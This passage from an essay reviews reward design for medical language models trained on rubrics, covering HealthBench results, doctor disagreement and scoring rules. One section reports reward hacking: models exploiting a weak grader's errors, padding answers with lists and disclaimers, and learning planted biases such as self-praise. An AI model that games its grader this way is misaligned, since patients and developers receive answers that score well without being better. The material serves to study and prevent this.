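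| Physician-edited rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Rubrics from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench-Hard. Most of the small model's gain on that test came from the unedited draft rubrics, although these already reflected which answer the physicians preferred. The physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of the pairs. For the rest, the rubric gives reasons for treating two physicians as right and the third as wrong, regardless of why they disagreed.

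Reasoning scores changed little with the draft rubrics but rose by 6.9 points with the physician-edited ones. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the scores changed little, but the second result is not negligible. More surprisingly, the small model's creative writing score rose from 13.2 to 55.3 after training with physician-edited medical rubrics. Lyu and colleagues think the model became better at following instructions in general. It may also have learned a style that model graders score highly, since a language model judged the creative writing too.

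Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, reduced HealthBench's physician-written criteria for tasks with health data to 29 general ones, such as not inventing information. A language model picks the relevant criteria for each prompt, and these count equally. Yang and colleagues trained models on the 29 criteria and tested them against the physicians' original ones. The models did about as well as models trained on the original criteria, at a much lower cost, and better than models trained on rubrics generated by GPT-4.1. They also did best on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with a different kind of rubric. Their answers did not get longer, but Yang and colleagues warn that a model could still learn stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers.

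A model can score higher without having learned more medicine. In one medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model earned 0.25 of the available reward before rubric training and never more than 0.38 during it. When the researchers showed the original model the rubric, it earned 0.75. It could already produce most of what the rubric rewarded, and training partly taught it to guess what a hidden rubric would contain, which is a useful skill if the rubric lists what patients need.

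### Exploiting the grader

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. To look for it, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same 12,519 medical prompts with two different graders. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority verdict of three much better models on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92.1%.

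Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the criteria newly credited by the grader since the last check that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in a parallel experiment with science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. With larger models of 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

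Some rejected credits may not be learned tricks, because the model writes a new answer at each check and some criteria become "newly credited" by chance. These will form a larger share of the new credits once real improvement slows. But the divergence also appears in other scores. With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, while the reward according to the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and barely fell.

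An ordinary validation study might not have predicted how different these graders would be in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders' verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria. The weak grader had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, while the best panel model reached only 80.9. The gap between the two graders is only about four points on a fixed set of answers, but a model in training moves towards the answers that its grader gets wrong, and these may be rare or absent in the validation set.

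Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause and found three types of failure. The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Explains the risks of both a clot and a bleed | Only the risk of a clot |
| The grader treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | States that her old ulcer raises the risk of bleeding | "Given your history, we should be careful" |
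| The grader accepts something on the same topic | 29.4% | Recommends another leg ultrasound after a week | A general suggestion to arrange follow-up |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria would probably prevent many of them. Human raters have similar trouble with implied content, and the physicians in *ClinConsensus* disagreed about it.

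Developers could also stop training sooner. Because the panel is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In the runs with a weak grader, this gap stopped shrinking roughly when the panel's reward peaked, while nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 steps, which may have limited the hacking in their study, although a step is not the same amount of training in the two studies.

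The evidence has two main weaknesses. The panel consists of language models, which could miss the same problems as the graders, and the researchers ran each setup only once.

### Exploiting the rubric

A perfect grader would still give 18/18 to the answer that lists every option for the 78-year-old woman. To separate faults in the rubric from faults in the grader, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel models to compare answers written before and after the model was trained with the strong grader. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred those of the original model, which was already a capable chatbot, on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

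| Quality | Before rubric training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

These judges, however, were prompted to count false claims and to mark down a long answer with several errors compared with a short, accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness depends on the number of errors, so a longer answer scores lower even if the same proportion of its claims is wrong. This seems to be roughly what happened. Answers that met more of the rubric's content requirements tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). The prompt therefore partly explains the verdict against the trained model,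 although a patient who reads more claims at the same error rate will still read more false ones.

The likely cause is the balance of the rubrics, in which criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

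HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of its weight on content and 22.5% on avoidance, and the conflict there was milder. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but the overall rating of its answers by judges without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A model can therefore gain a lot on HealthBench without giving better answers overall. This affects how we should interpret the gains in *ClinAlign* and *Health-SCORE*, which are largely gains on HealthBench.

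### The 89% against 34% result

A rubric that gives marks for listing can also distort a comparison between models and doctors, even if no one has trained the model on it. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of 89% for OpenAI's o1-preview on five cases about managing patients. In an earlier study using the same cases, doctors with ordinary reference sources scored 34%, doctors who could also use GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

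In the Substack post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the rubric measures how much an answer lists. One question on investigating unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. An abdominal CT scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. Another question, however, gives no points for clinically wrong choices of antibiotic. In a separate experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". The patient management problems of the 1960s had the same weakness and favoured students over experienced doctors.

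The objection to the rubric is sound, but it is less clear how much of the 55-point gap is due to long lists. GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same rubric. If long lists were enough to score well, GPT-4 should have done better, unless its lists were much shorter than o1-preview's.

allenlimd also argues that the model's advantage was small or absent wherever the scoring measured focused judgement, but two of the examples don't support this well. One is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that an answer included, which a long list should improve. The other is a set of six diagnostic cases on which o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than doctors with ordinary resources. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the study was too small to tell a large advantage from none.

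The best evidence against a pure listing effect comes from real emergency patients. Two physicians scored diagnoses by o1 and by two other physicians for 76 patients, without knowing which answers came from a model. The protocol in an earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), limited each list to five diagnoses. With the information available at triage, o1's list included the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. o1's advantage is real but far smaller than 55 points, and it concerns diagnosis, not management. Gustavo Carneiro makes the related point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task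 was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

Another problem with the management comparison is that the doctors' scores came from different graders in an earlier study. A fairer test would have the same graders mark both sets of answers without knowing their source, once with the original rubric and once with deductions for unnecessary tests.

Brodeur and colleagues do not appear to have directly answered the objection about listing. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, discussed the study with Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He defended it by saying that the model's diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data and isn't an artefact of written cases. The emergency results support that, but they can't show whether the management rubric was fair.

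### One right diagnosis or exactly the right list?

A second study, published the same month, seemed to show the opposite. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases and found that they were weakest at differential diagnosis, with failure rates often above 80%. The hospital group Mass General Brigham went further in its press release on the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reporting that every model failed more than 80% of the time.

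The scoring rules explain much of the contrast. In the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave a high score if the right diagnosis, or a very close one, appeared anywhere in the list. Rao and colleagues used questions with several correct options, and failed any answer that missed a correct option or added an incorrect one. Suppose the key for a woman with chest pain lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and pericarditis, and she turns out to have an embolism. A model that names those three plus a heart attack would get full marks under the first rule and fail under the second.

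An exact match is hard to achieve. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only 20% of the time. The results of Rao and colleagues fit this explanation. Every model's average accuracy, which seems to include partial credit, was between 81% and 90%, and the models scored only about 8 percentage points lower on questions about differential diagnosis than on questions about tests.

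Rao and colleagues suggest that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. A failure rate can't show this, because a model fails whether it names too few diagnoses or too many. The study also had no doctors for comparison, so we don't know how often they would have matched the key exactly.

Besides the scoring, the cases also differed, and Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off. They did find that models' average accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, so the weakness is probably real but much smaller than "80% failure" suggests.

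Neither rule would make a good reward by itself. Credit for including the right diagnosis would encourage longer lists unless the developer limited their length. An exact-match rule would penalize one sensible extra diagnosis as severely as a missed embolism. Under that rule, the model would also learn nothing from the hardest questions, because GRPO has nothing to compare when every answer in a group scores zero.

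### Random errors and consistent leanings

A harsh examiner or an unlucky mark can fail a candidate in a single examination, but training is less sensitive to both. If a grader scores every answer to a prompt 0.2 too low, their average also falls by 0.2 and the comparison between answers doesn't change. Random errors partly cancel out over many updates because they don't consistently favour better or worse answers. They still slow learning, and they may not cancel out for a rare emergency that appears in only a few prompts.

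Training is much more sensitive to a grader's consistent bias towards one kind of answer than to random error in its scores. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the grader also scores lists 0.02 too high. In a single comparison between a list and a focused answer, the random error in the difference is about 0.14, so the bias is too small to detect. Averaged over 10,000 comparisons, the random error shrinks to 0.0014, and the bias is 14 times as large. A developer who uses one model grader applies the same bias to every answer, unlike a school with many examiners.

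Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on HealthBench with four biases deliberately added to the reward. Each bias added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature. The model learned to exploit the three that favoured certain words, phrases of blessing, and praise of its own answer. It did not learn to exploit the fourth, which favoured a special format, perhaps because it rarely produced that format by chance and so seldom received the bonus.

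The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, below that of the original model. The bonuses for certain words and for blessings gave 44.4 and 43.2. The model learned a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, which would also make the bias harder for a developer to notice. A bonus of 0.5 is very large, though, so the experiment shows that models can learn a bias in the reward but not how small a bias they would pick up. The claim that random errors cancel rests on arithmetic, not on this experiment.

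Mistakes in a written rubric don't fit neatly into either category. HealthBench's faulty rubric for the breastfeeding woman would give the same wrong reward to every answer to her question throughout training. If other rubrics err in other directions, the mistake may affect only similar questions. But adding rubrics, like adding examiners, will not cancel out an opinion they share. If most rubrics favour an anticoagulant for patients like the 78-year-old woman, the model will learn to recommend the drug almost every time.

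## How should a reward treat a case with no single correct answer?

In the invented panel of ten doctors, six chose an anticoagulant for the 78-year-old woman with the tiny lung clot, three chose monitoring and one chose a repeat scan. A developer who trains a model on her case has to turn those votes into a reward. Training moves the model towards the answer with the highest reward, so the easiest way to compare reward designs is to work out which answer that is under each one.

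### Rewarding only what doctors agree on

One option is to resolve the disagreement before training starts. HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test of the tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot, uses "multi-stage physician adjudication", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. Adjudication usually means that other doctors settle the points the first ones disagree on.

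There is a good case for consensus, since a patient can follow only one plan and somebody has to choose it. Some minority opinions are also plain errors, which the other doctors can catch in discussion. If one panel member had voted for a clot-dissolving drug, a reward based on every vote would give that answer some credit, whereas adjudicators would reject it.

But none of the ten doctors made that error. If the adjudicators vote on the woman's treatment, the anticoagulant wins and becomes the only correct answer. If they drop every disputed criterion instead, the rubric might still reward asking about bleeding, saying when to seek urgent help and avoiding the clot-dissolving drug. Answers that recommend an anticoagulant, monitoring or nothing could then all earn full marks.

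Dropping disputed criteria also leaves less to learn from. HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated. Seven of OpenAI's models scored between 32.0% and 59.8% on the full HealthBench, but between 82.6% and 92.8% on the consensus version. GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same prompt, learns nothing from a criterion that all of them meet. (The consensus criteria cover basic behaviours, so they may be easier for reasons other than agreement.)

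Good doctors can score low even on a rubric that doctors have agreed on. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Either the physicians left out a lot that mattered, or the rubrics require more than a competent doctor would write. We can't tell which from the scores. OpenAI also built the test and ran it on its own models.

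Because doctors' time is expensive, *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among language models instead. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model removes faulty criteria and groups the rest by meaning. The method keeps a criterion only if all three models proposed some version of it. The grader gives +1 if an answer covers a criterion correctly, 0 if it omits it and −1 if it gets it wrong. Yes-or-no grading would give the same mark to an answer that omits the woman's old ulcer and one that claims the ulcer makes bleeding less likely.

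If all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, a model compares them in pairs, and its preference counts only if it stays the same when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. The table shows what each step added when Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Average of six medical tests | Following instructions (IFEval) |
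|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics from one model | 23.6 to 26.0 | 47.5 to 48.9 | 80.6 to 82.8 |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| With correct, missing and wrong | 36.4 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| With comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

Training with consensus rubrics gave clearly better results on HealthBench-Hard than training with rubrics from a single model, and two medical experts who did not know the source of the criteria found the consensus criteria more clinically relevant. Training with consensus rubrics also made the model much worse at following instructions, though the last step recovered most of that loss. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

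The agreement is between three language models, though, and they may all give the same answer when many doctors would dispute it. If all three apply the general rule for lung clots, "recommends an anticoagulant" is kept, while "explains that monitoring is an option" is dropped if one of them omits it. Another weakness is that all points have equal weight. An answer with two correct points and one wrong one averages 1/3, as does an answer with one correct point and two omissions, but the two should not score the same if the wrong point is a clot-dissolving drug.

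### Why partial credit still favours the majority

Developers who collect several opinions often keep the most common one. The *ClinAlign* rubrics, for example, follow the answer that most of the three physicians preferred. In the woman's case, recommending an anticoagulant would earn a reward of 1 and any other answer would earn 0.

Giving credit by panel share, much as aggregate scoring does in the script concordance test, looks fairer to the minority. An anticoagulant would earn 0.6, monitoring 0.3 and a repeat scan 0.1. If the model recommends these with probabilities a, m and s, its expected reward is:

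0.6a + 0.3m + 0.1s

A model that matches the panel, recommending the three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, earns 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. A model that always recommends an anticoagulant earns 0.60. The expected reward is a weighted average of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so it reaches its maximum of 0.60 only when the model gives the majority's answer every time.

GRPO would push the model toward the anticoagulant answer. In a group of ten answers that split the way the panel did, the anticoagulant answers score 0.14 above the average, the monitoring answers 0.16 below it and the repeat scan 0.36 below it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call the general problem preference collapse, in which training on a single reward amplifies the majority view and makes the model's answers less diverse.

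Always recommending the majority's plan for the same patient is defensible. A model that gave 30% of identical patients a different treatment would be choosing at random, which none of the ten doctors wants. But neither reward favors an answer that states the decision is close, or one that recommends monitoring for a patient who dreads another bleed.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A developer can ask the model how likely a doctor is to choose each option, then score those probabilities with the logarithmic rule, which forecasters have used for decades. The reward is ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the option chosen by a doctor drawn at random from a panel.

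| Stated probabilities (anticoagulant, monitoring, scan) | Cost if the doctor chose an anticoagulant | Monitoring | Scan | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.11 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.26 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Reporting the panel's real split costs 0.90 on average, and the overconfident 90/5/5 costs 1.26. This is not a peculiarity of these numbers. If p is the true share for each option, the extra cost of reporting q is the sum of p × ln(p/q), which is never negative and is zero only when the report is exactly right. Honesty therefore pays, whereas under partial credit it lost to always naming the favourite. (In practice a developer would set a minimum probability, such as 1%, so that one surprising vote can't produce an infinite penalty.)

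However, this rule rewards the model for predicting doctors' choices rather than for knowing medicine. If 60% of a panel would prescribe an anticoagulant, that doesn't mean the drug has a 60% chance of helping. In the study of 266 untreated patients, 3.1% had a new clot within 90 days. That rate would be the same whether a panel split 6–4 or 9–1 over how to respond to it. To reward good estimates of benefit, a developer would have to score the model's probabilities against patients' outcomes, preferably in a trial that compared treatment with no treatment.

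The woman also needs a recommendation, which a set of probabilities doesn't provide. The logarithmic rule works best when it scores only the probabilities in an answer and something else judges the recommendation.

### What dermatology adds

The medical evidence on scoring against a spread of opinions comes mainly from tests of image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Majority voting treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) instead counted the first image as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one, then rescored several classifiers.

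The new method changed the rankings of models on chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions, often putting a different model first. Its rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the experts' labels. But students had supplied the skin-lesion labels, and Lionetti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence yet on whether training with such labels would help.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied skin conditions, for which dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Evaluators usually reduce these lists to one label and treat it as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead inferred how probable each diagnosis was, drew many possible correct answers from those probabilities, and averaged the model's score across them.

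Suppose three dermatologists look at a rash. One ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, another ranks eczema first and ringworm second, and the third ranks psoriasis first and eczema second. If each first choice gets a weight of 1 and each second choice 1/2, the totals are 2.5 for eczema, 1.5 for psoriasis and 0.5 for ringworm. Dividing by their sum, 4.5, gives probabilities of 56%, 33% and 11%. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), which uses similar dermatology data, calls such numbers plausibilities. A model that answers "eczema" scores 1 against the single label but only 0.56 on average against the plausibilities. Ignoring the uncertainty therefore tends to make models look better than they are.

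Stutz and colleagues separate uncertainty due to unreliable labelling from uncertainty due to having too little information about the patient. More or better dermatologists can reduce the labelling uncertainty, but even perfect dermatologists could not remove the other kind, because a photograph may not contain the answer.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* found signs of this limit in magnified images of skin lesions. Dermatologists agreed with one another less on images that models consistently misclassified (kappa 0.275) than on ordinary images (kappa 0.456). Poor image quality explained only part of the difficulty.

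Removing disputed cases would discard much of the data in this field. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports how often three dermatologists agreed about photographs taken in clinics, and how often a model and other dermatologists included the reference diagnosis among their top three diagnoses.

| Panel's agreement | Share of cases | Model | Dermatologists |
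|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 29.5% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two of three agreed | 29.5% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| All disagreed | 40.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |

Keeping only the unanimous cases would discard about 70% of the data. Yet the dermatologists' advantage over the model appeared only in those cases, except on photographs that patients sent in themselves, where the dermatologists were ahead at every level of agreement. It seems sensible to keep disputed cases but report them separately.

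Dermatology is easier than the woman's case in one respect, because the rash has a cause, even if no one can identify it from a photograph, and the plausibilities are estimates of that fact. The panel's 6–3–1 split partly reflects disagreement about how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, which no fact about her body would settle.

### Several reward functions, or a spread of rewards

A single reward function can only rank an anticoagulant above monitoring for this woman, below it, or level with it. Halpern and colleagues train several reward functions and give each a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer. If the tenth doctor would choose monitoring when forced to decide, two functions that rank the options in opposite orders, with weights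 of 0.6 and 0.4, would match the panel. The developer could then train a separate model on each function.

Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the resulting models. A system can show or combine the answers from all the models, choose the model that fits the user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to the weights. The random draw suits stories and pictures better than treatment, since it would give the woman a 40% chance of monitoring regardless of what she feared. Choosing by her preference is much more attractive, but we can't tell from vote shares alone why people voted as they did. Many different sets of reward functions would produce the same shares, so the function that favours monitoring may not represent a consistent fear of bleeding.

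A set of functions that matches the panel's votes can also reproduce its errors. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the functions that disagree most with the population and keep the rest roughly calibrated, but the guarantee is loose. If the average squared error starts at 0.01, under one version of the theorem the developer removes only functions that disagree with people more than 70% of the time, and the remaining shares can have a typical error of up to 30 percentage points. These are worst-case limits, and real sets may do much better. But the method still selects functions for removal by how unpopular their views are, so it may remove a view that is rare but correct.

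*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reward model to predict both an average reward and how widely opinions vary around it. Comparisons between answers can't determine both numbers alone, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The method therefore adds two labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one.

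Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so the answer is twice as controversial. The training procedure also applies the logarithmic rule to the share of people who preferred each answer, so it doesn't discard split votes. In the experiments, though, the labels for the bars came from other reward models or language models, whose errors could distort the estimated disagreement.

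Fang and colleagues assume that opinions form a bell curve, with most people near the average. When a panel splits into two camps, its opinions form two peaks, and the average may be a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption. Its model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible reward remains, then repeats this many times to produce a distribution. The distributions had more peaks when human raters disagreed more.

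A developer still has to turn the distribution into a decision. Wang and colleagues tested a cautious rule that scores an answer near the lower end of its likely rewards, and it improved decisions on general benchmarks. In medicine, the rule could favour evasive answers. Suppose the six doctors give "start an anticoagulant" 9 out of 10, the three who favour monitoring give it 3, and the tenth gives it 5. The average is 6.8 and the standard deviation is about 2.7. All ten give "see your doctor" a 5, so its standard deviation is zero. If the rule subtracts one standard deviation from the average, "see your doctor" scores higher, at 5 against about 4.

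The evidence for all three methods comes from general preference data. None of the studies trained a model on doctors' disagreements about patients.

### Giving defensible plans equal credit

Asking doctors for the best plan doesn't show how many other plans they would accept. A doctor who prefers an anticoagulant may still consider monitoring reasonable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Malaysian participants mark each of three answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of 107 prompts about life in Malaysia. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the support of two or more people, and a reward for the single best answer would have credited only one of them.

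This shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it is weak evidence that they agree on which ones. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues also warn that an answer is not valid just because it came second. For medical training, doctors would have to say which plans fall within accepted practice, and why.

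*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians? (2026)* applies a similar idea to rubrics for a test that uses patients' records. A language model writes the rubrics, with instructions to check the reasoning instead of the conclusion whenever a claim is debatable. For decisions that affect safety, it must also include a criterion that the response makes no dangerous recommendation. The weak point is that the language model decides what counts as debatable.

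For the woman, such a rubric might have these criteria. The points are invented.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends either an anticoagulant or monitoring with repeat ultrasound as the provisional plan | 6 |
| Correctly weighs the risk of a new clot against her old ulcer | 4 |
| Explains how the plan would change if she feared a bleed more than a clot | 5 |
| Recommends a clot-dissolving drug | −15 |

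An answer that commits to either plan and meets the next two criteria earns all 15 points. "Start an anticoagulant" with no explanation earns 6. An answer that weighs the risks and lists every option without choosing earns 4, although a similar list received full marks under the rubric in the previous section. An answer that recommends the clot-dissolving drug loses any points it earned elsewhere.

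Giving both plans equal credit does not make the model choose them equally often. If it already recommends an anticoagulant 95% of the time, the 6 points do nothing to lower that rate. The rate may even rise if arguments for treatment are easier for the model to write. A stock paragraph about old ulcers could also earn the 4 points without having influenced the plan.

### Asking what the choice depends on

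A developer can test whether the reasoning influences the plan by changing the facts of a case. In the invented example from the first section, treatment prevented 2.5 clots and caused 2 major bleeds per 100 patients, so its benefit and harm are equal if a bleed is 1.25 times as bad as a clot. The developer could write two versions with these figures, one in which the patient considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot and one in which she considers them equally bad. The model should advise against treatment in the first version and for it in the second, so a program could check both answers.

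This turns a dispute about values into a question with a correct answer, but only if the case supplies the figures. For a woman with one tiny clot, nobody knows those figures well. The reward should also give credit for asking about the patient's preferences, because a plan can't be fitted to them until they are known.

Current models seem to need encouragement to seek missing information. *InclusionMed* (2026) sorted the criteria in HealthBench Professional into eight groups and found that seven of ten recent models were weakest at gathering and clarifying information. The ten models earned a median of 66.1% of the available credit. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 74.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst, with 55.2%. In the original HealthBench, missing context was associated with more disagreement among doctors.

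But rewarding every question would train a model to ask too many. A question should earn credit only if a possible reply would change the plan. Asking the woman which outcome she fears more would earn credit, and so would asking for an expert to re-read the scan, because she may not have a clot. Asking about hay fever would earn none, because no reply would change the plan.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when they have enough information. It uses 16 clinical scoring systems, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold. One of them, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

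A case is decidable if the lowest and highest possible totals fall on the same side of the threshold. Suppose a 78-year-old has high blood pressure and the notes don't mention diabetes. The total is already 2, so the missing fact can't change the conclusion. Now suppose a 60-year-old has high blood pressure, no heart failure and no diabetes, and the notes don't mention strokes. The total could be 1 or 3, so no one can say whether the risk is high.

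A physician wrote 188 such cases, and each model answered only for scoring systems it could explain correctly. The table shows the accuracy of four of the eight models when the researchers simply asked for a judgement.

| Model | All facts given | Facts missing but case decidable | Facts missing and case undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% |
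| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 64% |

All of these models are now old, but the way they failed matters for training. In 76% of the errors that Watanabe and colleagues analysed, the model filled a gap with a plausible value and continued, as doctors do when they make different assumptions about an incomplete case. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on undecidable cases from 9% to 38%, but asking the models to check their own answers did not help.

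When Watanabe and colleagues encouraged Gemini 3 Pro to admit uncertainty, its accuracy on undecidable cases rose from 53% to 60% and stayed at 98% on decidable ones. The correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was weak and not statistically significant (−0.35, p = 0.097). These results don't support their claim that reducing premature conclusions inevitably increases unnecessary refusals to decide.

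They are right, though, that earlier tests were flawed because an incomplete case nearly always called for abstention. If a developer trained on such cases, a model that answered "unable to determine" whenever a fact was missing would earn almost full marks. The training set also needs incomplete cases that can still be decided, with a penalty for refusing to decide them. These are easy to write for decisions based on scoring systems, because a threshold makes it possible to check whether the missing fact could change the answer. Most treatment decisions have no threshold, so doctors would have to judge whether a missing fact matters, and they might disagree.

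### Matching the reward to the cause

The four causes of disagreement call for different rewards, and the evidence from medicine is much better for some than for others.

| Why doctors disagree | Suitable reward | Evidence from medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One of them made an error | Criteria that doctors have adjudicated, with a large penalty for dangerous advice | Training on rubrics raises scores on medical tests, but no study isolates the effect of adjudication |
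| The case lacks information | Credit for questions that could change the plan, and a penalty for needless refusals | *ClinDet-Bench* tested models but did not train them |
| Research does not settle the matter | Equal credit for defensible plans, with a separate score for stated probabilities | Studies of X-rays and skin images tested models but did not train them on the spread of opinions |
| Doctors or patients weigh risks differently | Credit for fitting the plan to the patient's values, or several reward functions | None for training, since the studies of several reward functions used general preference data |

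Before using the table, a developer has to find out why the doctors disagreed, which takes their reasons as well as their votes. The three psychiatrists' scores looked like noise until interviews revealed their different priorities, so it would help to collect a sentence of explanation with every vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two general preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure error explained less than a quarter of it. The share explained by error could be quite different in medicine, because doctors can be wrong about facts in ways that people choosing between two chatbot replies often can't.

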